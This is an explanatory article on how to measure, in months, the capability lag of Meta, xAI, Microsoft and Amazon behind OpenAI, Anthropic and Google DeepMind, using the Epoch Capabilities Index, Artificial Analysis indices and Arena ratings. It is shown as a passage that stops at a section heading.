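# How far Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in measured AI capability

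## What does it mean to say that an AI developer is six months behind?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text, and often images and code, to answer questions, write software and carry out other tasks. A few companies build the most capable ones, and each releases new versions every few weeks or months. People who follow the field often describe the gap between these companies in time. When they say that one developer is "six months behind" another, they usually mean that its best model now performs about as well as the other's best model did six months ago. The number depends on the test, the rule for matching scores with dates and, more than one might expect, the day of the comparison.

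### The seven companies

The leading labs are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, which makes Gemini. The second-tier developers are Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, four other large US companies that also train their own models but have mostly scored lower.

For years, Meta let anyone download its Llama models. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first model in its new Muse family, from a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and is also called SpaceXAI.

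Microsoft has a series of small models called Phi and a newer family called MAI. In June 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven MAI models and plans for a "superintelligence lab". The seven included Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* took the launch as a sign that Microsoft, after a difficult dependence on OpenAI, did not want to depend on Anthropic in the same way.

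Amazon added four models to its Nova family in December 2025 (Amazon, 2025). By July 2026 it was winding down most of the line to concentrate on a single new model (Constantin, 2026). The model it released on 1 December 2026 is called Ergo rather than Nova (Amazon, 2026).

Amazon's or Microsoft's lag refers only to the models that the company develops itself. Both also sell other companies' models, which can confuse the comparison. Herrera (2026) wrote in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* that, for most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value to the AI industry has been hosting data centers for companies such as Anthropic. A customer who runs Claude on Amazon's cloud is using a leading lab's model.

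Treating OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading group is a convention, but it has some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the models that have set the frontier since September 2024, and the first four all came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) treats Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the American labs for Chinese developers to match.

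Others divide the leaders from the followers differently. *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, names only Microsoft, Amazon and Apple as big technology companies outside the top group. FutureSearch considers xAI and Meta alongside the three leading labs as contenders for first place, partly because both own so much computing hardware, though it notes that Meta's spending did not pay off with Llama 4. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to "five leading labs" when discussing who uses the most chips. Google's place among the leaders can also be doubted. When scaling01 fitted a trend to each lab's scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks that the firm Artificial Analysis runs, Google was already behind the Chinese developers.

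The second-tier companies dispute that they are behind. Meta said in September 2026 that it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). A month later, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a "frontier model". *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) called the launch an important test of the company's investments. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) put that model at 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

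Microsoft and Amazon put more weight on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 achieves 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's coding performance at 5% of the price. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon competitive but "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

### Why months and not points

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. DeepSWE and ProgramBench are two public benchmarks of agentic coding, in which a model works through a software task by itself over many steps. In results Amazon published, its model Ergo led Claude Opus 5.5 by about three points on DeepSWE (74.2 to 71.3) but trailed it by about 45 points on ProgramBench (23.5 to 68.8).

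Part of the problem is that ability varies by task, which no choice of unit can fix. But a point also represents different amounts of progress on different benchmarks. Amazon's table includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Between those two models, the DeepSWE score rose by 2 points and the ProgramBench score by almost 45. Being two points behind OpenAI could therefore mean being a whole generation behind on DeepSWE but almost level on ProgramBench. Few people outside the field know how to convert points into progress on each benchmark.

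Saturation makes the problem worse. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work in the same table, appears to be nearing that point. All thirteen models score between 78.7 and 90.8, including one that scored zero on ProgramBench, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher than the newer Claude Fable 5.2. On such a test, a follower can appear to close the gap because the leaders' scores have little room left to rise.

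Percentage scores compress differences even well below the ceiling. One remedy, used by the analyst scaling01, is to convert each score p (written as a fraction) to its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A rise from 50% to 60% is about 0.41 on the logit scale, while a rise from 90% to 95% is about 0.75, despite being half as many percentage points. The conversion cut the average error by 37% when scaling01 used Artificial Analysis scores to predict Epoch Capabilities Index scores.

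That index, the ECI for short, combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that one purpose of the index is to keep models comparable when single benchmarks saturate. Gaps on the index are still measured in points, however, which are hard to interpret on their own. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 ECI points. To explain the size of that gap, it adds that 8 points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that the average lag was four months.

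A lag stated in months is useful for making decisions. If the lag is four months, a customer can think back to what the best models could do four months ago and ask whether that would be good enough. Someone drafting a safety rule can ask what has to be in place before a second company has the same abilities. Months also allow comparisons between tests with different scales, where a gap of 8 points on one can't be compared directly with a gap in points on another. On a version of the ECI that covers only cyber capabilities, Epoch AI placed the top open-weight model where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. By that measure, open-weight models were further behind in cyber work than in general.

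The number of months that a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leaders are improving. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods. A lag of a few months behind fast-improving leaders can therefore be a larger gap in capability than a lag of a year behind leaders whose progress has stalled.

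### Two gaps and two directions

The frontier on any date is the highest score that any publicly released model had reached by then. This frontier runs somewhat behind what the leading labs have in house. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, though scaling01 cautions that the early version may not have been the one that Anthropic later launched. The followers' released models also trail their internal ones, and outsiders seldom know the size of the gap for either group.

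A second-tier developer is six months behind if its model reached a given score six months after a leading lab first did. On a chart with dates along the bottom, scores up the side and one rising line for each company, this lag, or time gap, is the horizontal distance between two lines. The vertical distance is the score gap, which is the number of points separating the companies' best models on a given date.

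The horizontal distance can be measured backward or forward from today. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Anyone with a table of scores and release dates can estimate the first. The second is a forecast, which requires assumptions about computing power, staff and future rates of progress.

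Unless a claim specifies otherwise, "six months behind" nearly always means that the follower now matches what the leader could do six months ago. People easily confuse this backward-looking gap with the forward-looking one, which is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two need not be equal, and when scaling01 estimated both for Chinese developers in July 2026, the forward-looking gap was longer.

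### A worked example

Companies release models one at a time, so the lag does not change smoothly. Suppose two invented labs, Alder and Birch, run their models on the same test. Alder, the leader, releases models on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September that score 100, 106 and 112. Birch follows with models on 1 March and 1 November that score 100 and 112.

| Date | What happens | Alder's best | Birch's best | Score gap | Birch's lag |
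|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Alder releases a model | 100 | none | – | – |
| 1 March | Birch releases a model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 months |
| 1 May | Alder releases a model | 106 | 100 | 6 | 4 months |
| 1 September | Alder releases a model | 112 | 100 | 12 | 8 months |
| 31 October | Nothing | 112 | 100 | 12 | 10 months |
| 1 November | Birch releases a model | 112 | 112 | 0 | 2 months |

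On 1 March Birch scores 100, two months after Alder first did, so its lag at release is two months. Its running lag on any given day is the time since Alder first reached Birch's best score. Birch has nothing new for the next eight months, so the running lag grows by one month every month and reaches ten months on the last day of October. The next day Birch matches a model that Alder released on 1 September, and the running lag drops back to two months. On a chart, the running lag forms a sawtooth, rising steadily until Birch matches a newer Alder model and then dropping sharply.

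So Birch can accurately be described as two months behind at release, ten months behind just before its next release, or six months behind on average over the whole cycle. In general, the peak lag equals the lag at release plus the time between the follower's releases, and the average lag equals the lag at release plus half that time. A company can therefore reduce its average lag just by releasing more often, even if none of its models arrives closer to the leader's.

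A new model does not always reduce the lag this much. If Birch's November model had scored 106, the lag would have fallen only to six months, because Alder had reached 106 on 1 May. If it had scored 100 again, the lag would have kept rising as if Birch had released nothing.

In March and April the two labs have the same best score, yet Birch's running lag grows from two months to four. Measured by the score gap, Birch is not behind at all in those months. The case for still counting a lag is that Alder has presumably been working on its next model since January, so the release on 1 May reveals progress that was already under way. How much weight that deserves depends on how steadily the leader really advances, which we can't tell from the release dates alone.

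The example also shows that a lag can be measured backward or forward in time. On 31 October, Birch is ten months behind measured backward but only one day behind measured forward, because it reaches Alder's best score the next day. No outsider could have known that from the table that evening.

Companies differ widely in how long their running lag grows between releases. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and Muse Wonder on 12 October, so its running lag had three chances to fall in about six months. Amazon presented its Nova 2 models one December and Ergo the next. If Amazon released nothing better in between, its running lag grew for a year before it could fall. Musk said on 10 November 2026 that Grok 4.8 had moved on to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning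 Before Limited Rollout* (2026). However good the model already was, xAI's running lag would keep growing until the public could use it or another improved Grok.

Alder's and Birch's scores match exactly, but in practice a follower's model usually scores between two of the leaders' models. The lag then also depends on whether it is measured from the lower-scoring model, the higher-scoring one, or a line drawn through all the leaders' models. Any figure for how many months Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon has trailed therefore needs to come with the measure used and an estimate of how large the error could be.

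## How are test scores turned into a lag in months?

Real models can rarely be compared as simply as those of Alder and Birch, which were all run on one test that never became too easy. Tests that separated the best models in early 2024 no longer do so, and few models from that time have been run on the tests in use today. To follow a lag over several years, an analyst has to put old and new models on one scale, then find the date when the leading labs were at the follower's current level. Both steps involve choices that can change the estimated lag by a month or more.

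### One scale from many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers worked at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. Their method assigns one number to every AI model, its capability, and two numbers to every benchmark, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then:

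expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. As capability rises from far below the difficulty to far above it, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%. This type of formula comes from item response theory, which was originally used to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

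The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. At higher capabilities, WeirdML separates models slightly better because ARC-AGI has begun to saturate. Putting 156 and 162 into the formula gives 90% and 97% on ARC-AGI, compared with 70% and 79% on WeirdML.

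Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on this scale through other models' scores. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test and a new model scored 73% on a hard one. A third model, released in between, took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the middle model is about 20 points above the old one (88% against 50%), and the new model is about 20 points above the middle one (73% against 27%). That puts the new model about 40 points above the old one.

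Nobody knows the slopes in advance either, so each test needs results from many models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used a standard least-squares program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or computing power, so the researchers did not build in the steady rise in capability over time that the results show.

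Reducing each AI model to one number is a strong simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. It works fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. The statistical model explained on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. It is less accurate where a lab specializes. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

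### What the numbers 130 and 150 mean

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Doubling them all while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point and a unit, which they did by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at zero and its slope at one. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 had an estimated capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

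For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that those two models score 130 and 150. A gap of 0.84 becomes a gap of 20, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI intends it to be linear, so that a ten-point gain is equally impressive at any level. It also estimates that, when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR in human working time.

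A model's score depends on which tests people happened to run. To measure how much, Epoch AI used a technique called the bootstrap for its table of 1 September 2026. It drew scores at random from its full collection, allowing repeats, until it had a new collection of the same size, and then refitted the whole statistical model. It did this 500 times, and each AI model's 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. Grok 4.6, for instance, has a central score of 156.15 and an interval from 154.48 to 158.27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they define the scale, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

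Epoch AI has since replaced the bootstrap. A report of 4 November 2026 by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, announced a Bayesian version of the index. The S-shaped formula is unchanged, but the new method starts with a very wide range of possible values for each capability and narrows it with the benchmark scores. The published figure is now the average of the remaining range. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that have only taken tests far too easy or too hard for them.

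Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in the September table, 162.48. In a report of 17 November 2026, Epoch AI described Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the two models at the top of its index. Neither existed when Epoch AI collected the September data, so a lag calculated from that table shows how far behind a follower was in the summer of 2026, not how far behind it is now.

### How many days a point is worth

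Thirteen models set a new record on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through their scores. The line rises 14 points a year, or one point about every 26 days.

This conversion from points to months does not hold for all periods. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That line rises by only 6 points a year, so one point equals about two months. If a trailing company's best model belongs to this older generation, its lag can look much longer or shorter depending on which line an analyst uses.

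The study by Ho and colleagues offers a partial check on the newer rate. They estimated that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which converts to about 13 ECI points a year (about 11 to 16). When they allowed the rate to change over time, it rose in spring 2024 from roughly 8 points a year to 16. Both estimates rely on Epoch AI's data, so the check isn't independent, but it suggests that 14 points a year is reasonable for the recent past and too fast for 2023.

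### Two ways to date a score

Grok 4.6, which xAI released on 12 August 2026, scored 156.15. Turning that score into a lag requires a date when the leading labs were at the same level, and there are two common ways to find it.

The first-match method measures the lag from the release of the earliest leading-lab model that scored at least as high. Here that is OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which was released on 5 February 2026 and scored 156.22. The lag from that date to 12 August is 188 days, or 6.2 months.

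The trend-line method finds the day when the line through the frontier models, rather than any individual model, passes the follower's score. Epoch AI's line is at 156.05 on 8 January 2026 and 156.32 a week later, so it passes the follower's 156.15 on about 10 January. That makes the lag 7.0 months.

Repeating both calculations with the ends of Grok 4.6's interval gives a range. All the lags below are calculations from Epoch AI's September table.

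| Score used for Grok 4.6 | First leading-lab model to match it | Lag by first match | Day the trend line passes it | Lag by trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158.27 (upper end) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 5.3 months | 6 March 2026 | 5.2 months |
| 156.15 (central) | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 months | 10 January 2026 | 7.0 months |
| 154.48 (lower end) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 8.0 months | 28 November 2025 | 8.4 months |

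The central estimates differ by almost a month because GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly below the trend line. On its release date, the line stood at 157.14, nearly a point above the model's score, so OpenAI's new record came more than three weeks later than the trend predicted. The first-match method counts the lag from the model's release, while the trend-line method counts from the earlier date when the line reached that score.

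First matching has the advantage of using a real event. On 10 January 2026, the best model on the index was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.07, so nobody outside the labs could yet use a model as good as Grok 4.6. 5 February is the better date for a customer who wants to know how long ago the leaders first sold an equally capable model.

The disadvantage is that the lag moves in jumps. GPT-5.3 Codex beat Grok 4.6 by 0.07 points. If Grok had scored a tenth of a point higher, the first match would have been one of the models that OpenAI released on 5 March, and the lag would have been 5.3 months instead of 6.2. Another two points would not have reduced it further. On the trend line, a tenth of a point always changes the lag by two to three days. The trend line is therefore better for comparing several followers, provided that the leading labs advance at a fairly even pace.

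The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because they include the uncertainty in Grok 4.6's score but treat the leaders' scores as exact. The interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, 153.70 to 159.65, is wider than Grok 4.6's. Epoch AI's 90% band for a new frontier model's score around 8 January runs from 153.3 to 160.1. A fair summary is that Grok 4.6 was six or seven months behind at release on this index, and the decimals are useful only for checking the arithmetic.

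### When does a follower count as level?

Epoch AI has published lags for groups of developers, using somewhat different rules. For each day in its comparison of China and the United States, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best US model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

The two methods agree for most models, because the last day on which the leader was no better is also the day before it first matched the model's score. They differ when scores are equal or nearly so. Under Epoch AI's rule, Grok 4.6 was equal to GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI only moved ahead with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, which makes the lag 5.3 months instead of 6.2.

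The rule makes an even larger difference to Alder and Birch. By this rule, Birch's lag starts only on 1 May, when Alder moves ahead, so at the end of October it is six months instead of ten. Both counts are valid, but the six-month count measures how long the leader has been ahead, while the ten-month count measures how old the follower's level of capability is.

With this rule, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap was never below four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the analysis was done, before the end of January 2026, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 later did.

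Epoch AI used a more generous test to compare open-weight and closed models. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the bootstrap refits. By this test, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

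A gap of 8 points would suggest a lag three months longer than the published one, and the generous definition therefore accounts for about two of those three months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average lag of open models at three months.

The lags for xAI and Meta are therefore not directly comparable with the averages of seven months for Chinese labs and four months for open models, which follow a different rule. Grok 4.6's lag of 6.2 months is for a single day, with no tolerance for near-ties. Epoch AI's averages allow for near-ties, which makes Grok look worse by comparison, but they also include all the days between releases, when the running lag grows, which makes Grok look better.

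### Lags for single companies

Epoch AI's two averages do not give separate figures for Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. Ho and colleagues come closest to a comparison by company when they note that the ten best models of late 2025, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and other labs, were within about 0.2 units of one another. They judged that, at a rate of progress of 0.55 units a year, these labs were probably a few months apart.

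Most lag figures for individual companies come from people outside Epoch AI who convert its scores into months using their own methods. One such table, from February 2026, used a trend line rising 15 points a year and listed each developer's smallest and largest lag. xAI's lag ranged from 1.0 month in July 2025 to 11.5 months in April 2025, and Meta's from 5.0 months in July 2024 to 19.5 months in February 2026. The table did not include Microsoft or Amazon.

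The leading labs had lags too, of up to about seven months for Google DeepMind and Anthropic and almost six for OpenAI, because every lab falls behind the trend line between its own releases. Anthropic's smallest lag was 1.2 months, and xAI's was slightly shorter. The largest lags separate the leading labs from the others much more clearly than the smallest lags do.

Those largest lags also depend most on the method. xAI's 11.5 months is its lag just before Epoch AI's release date for Grok 3, when its best model on the index was Grok-2. Grok-2 scores 130.76 in the September table. The first leading-lab models to beat that score were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, so the first-match lag on 9 April 2025 was 6.9 months.

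The difference comes from OpenAI's jump in scores with its first reasoning models. Before their release, no leading-lab model in the table had scored above 130.00. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.64. A trend line spreads this jump over many months, so it assigns Grok-2's level to a date before any leading lab had reached it. First matching puts the whole jump on one day. Neither method shows what the labs had in development, but 6.9 months is closer to what users experienced.

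The release date is another source of error. Epoch AI's September table lists Grok 3 under 9 April 2025, but its data for the China comparison also gives 17 February as the publication date. Using the earlier date would cut xAI's largest first-match lag to 5.2 months. Meta's lag kept growing beyond 19.5 months because the company released nothing better until April 2026.

### Why an average score can't be followed over time

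The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler than the ECI because it is just a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October 2026, with nine tests in four equally weighted areas.

| Area | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
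| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete office workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainers to accept the work | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks in the same way | 15% |
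| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions correctly (10%) without making answers up (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

About 60% of the index now comes from held-out tests, whose questions or answers are private so that developers can't train their models on them. Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces a rating based partly on comparisons between pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A rating of 1,812, the best in October, therefore counts as about 66% and adds almost ten points to a model's total.

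A weighted average is easy to understand, and readers can see exactly where a lead comes from. But unlike the ECI, it has no parameter for test difficulty, so if the firm replaces an easy test with a hard one, every model's score falls. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, while the 61 that SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.6 came from the version in use in August. Putting both scores on one chart would make October's best model look worse than an August model from a follower.

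A new version also changes the gaps between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose developer planned to release its weights, was 12 points behind the leader on version 5. On version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis had introduced only in September, the gap between open and closed models was 3 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which is new in version 5 and has a weight of 15%, Kimi scored 34% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. That difference accounts for almost four of the 12 points. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of an older test, accounts for another three. The gap quadrupled largely because Artificial Analysis changed what it measured, and a lag in months calculated from the gap would have jumped too.

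Such changes are frequent. Version 2.1 lasted a single day in August 2025. Version 4.0 appeared in January 2026, and by the end of October none of its tests remained in the index in its original form. The turnover has a good reason, since tests that no longer separate the best models are of little use for choosing between them. The newsletter writer datamager, who reworked the firm's data to get a continuous measure, also regards the resets as deliberate choices, not mistakes. But the resets make the index unsuitable for measuring lags, except between models scored on the same version.

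Artificial Analysis addressed this problem in October by launching a second index, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the same approach that Epoch AI uses. The firm now uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and still uses the Intelligence Index to rank current models. The two ways of dating a follower's score on the ECI should also work on the Progress Index.

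The two scales may give different lags because they draw on different data. Artificial Analysis uses its own evaluations. Epoch AI combines its own evaluations with results from outside leaderboards and developers' reports, so its scale goes back further but its test conditions are less uniform.

A model can have several scores on the same version of an index, because users can choose how much effort it puts into each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much. The Progress Index charts show each model at its best setting, so a lag measured from them compares the companies' models at full effort, which may be more than most customers pay for.

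## Can rankings by human vote show who is behind?

The ECI and the Artificial Analysis indices are based mostly on tasks with a fixed scoring rule. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, people instead choose which of two answers they prefer. Arena has been running since 2023 and includes models from all seven companies. Its ratings separate strong models from weak ones but can't reliably put the best models in order, and they are even harder to convert into months of lag than benchmark scores are.

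### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after learning the names do not affect the ranking.

Simply counting wins would punish models that happened to face strong rivals. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives every AI model one rating and picks the ratings that best predict all the recorded votes. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B, leaving ties aside, is:

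chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the rival's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. For a lead of 25 points, the exponent is −0.0625 and the chance of winning is 53.6%, so the higher-rated model would win about 54 of 100 votes. For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and the chance is 64%, so voters would still prefer the lower-rated model's answer more than a third of the time.

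Ratings also carry sampling error, which shrinks as votes come in. Arena shows this error as a rank spread next to each model's rank. The best rank in the spread assumes the model's true rating is at the top of its confidence interval and every rival's is at the bottom, and the worst rank assumes the reverse. Two models are tied if their spreads overlap.

People also tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, whether or not the content is better. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described a correction called style control, which adds differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation. Part of the credit for a win then goes to these features instead of the model. The length difference is divided by the two answers' total length, so a gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) counts much less between answers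 of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40.

Of the style features, length affected votes most. With style control, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Style control can also overcorrect, because working through a problem in writing makes an answer both longer and more accurate, and the calculation can't fully separate the two, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later tried the same approach with emoji and emotional tone.

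### Four companies within 25 points

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, used the style-controlled ratings to argue that the leading companies were converging. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. In the previous year's report, the top four models had spanned about 97 points. Meta's rating was 1,335 and had hardly changed since early 2025.

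Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that its model would win about 53% of votes between the two. Its 168-point lead over Meta corresponds to 72%. On these figures, one second-tier developer was level with the leading labs and another, Meta, was far behind all of them.

By the end of the year they had changed places. On 8 April 2026, MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) still had a Grok model fourth. Meta's Muse Spark joined the ranking the next day. The table below uses an Arena ranking from shortly before 18 November 2026. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

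| Developer | Best rating | Rank | Rank spread | Votes that Google's best model would win against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 1 | 1–3 | – |
| Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 3 | 1–8 | 52% |
| Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 4 | 3–10 | 53% |
| OpenAI | 1,485 ± 4 | 23 | 13–34 | 56% |
| xAI | 1,475 ± 5 | 40 | 25–55 | 57% |
| Amazon | 1,427 ± 10 | 120 | 99–151 | 64% |
| Microsoft | 1,256 ± 5 | 325 | 319–327 | 83% |

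Arena (2026) calculated its ranking of 22 November from 9.2 million votes on 427 models. The top of that ranking looks much the same. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Wonder is fourth with 1,512. Google, Anthropic and Meta hold the first 15 places.

Amazon's and Microsoft's ranks are weak evidence of what the two companies can do now, because their newer models are missing from the ranking. Amazon's best entry is an experimental chat model from February 2026, and Ergo came out after this ranking. Microsoft's best entry is Phi-4, a small model that anyone can download. MAI-1-preview, which Arena added in August 2025, is no longer listed, and none of Microsoft's newer MAI language models appears.

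Style control still makes a large difference. In another Arena ranking from autumn 2026, without it, Amazon's best entry is 53rd instead of 120th, Meta's is seventh instead of third, and xAI's is 51st instead of 40th. The two rankings are from different days, so new votes may explain a difference of a few places, but they are unlikely to explain Amazon's difference of 67.

### Why the ratings don't convert into months

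The first-match method from the previous section can also be applied to Arena ratings. The first model from a leading lab to rate at least as high as Muse Wonder was Gemini 4 Argon. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records its arrival on 30 September, which would put Meta 12 days behind when it launched Muse Wonder.

If Muse Wonder had rated nine points lower, at 1,503, the first model to match it would have been Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the rankings in February, and the lag would have been eight months. A model rated nine points above another is expected to win 51.3% of the votes between them.

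The lag is this unstable because the top ratings barely rose for most of 2026. In the November ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points, Claude Fable 5 from June has 1,504 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,502. Between February and June, the frontier on the ECI rose by about six points, more than it usually gains in five months, but the top Arena rating hardly changed.

The most likely explanation is that most requests are too easy to show the difference. Arena presents its text ranking as showing which model is best at "everyday chat". When it introduced a separate ranking for expert-level requests in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified. On hard problems, voters may also be unable to tell which of two confident answers is right.

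OpenAI's position also suggests that voters' preferences no longer match measured ability. A version of Epoch AI's *Models* from before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the top places on the ECI lists an OpenAI model from 3 September 2026 first, with 166 points. OpenAI has six of the top ten places and Anthropic has the other four. On Arena, however, OpenAI's best model is only 23rd, behind models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot.

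The ratings also change after they are published. xAI's best rating was 1,495 in March and 1,475 in November, although a company's best result should never get worse. Either Arena removed the March model or its rating fell. One possible cause is that, since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through. These chats contain longer and harder requests, with more coding. A model no longer on the site gets no votes on the new mix of requests, so its old rating and a new model's rating are partly based on different questions.

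### The two Mavericks

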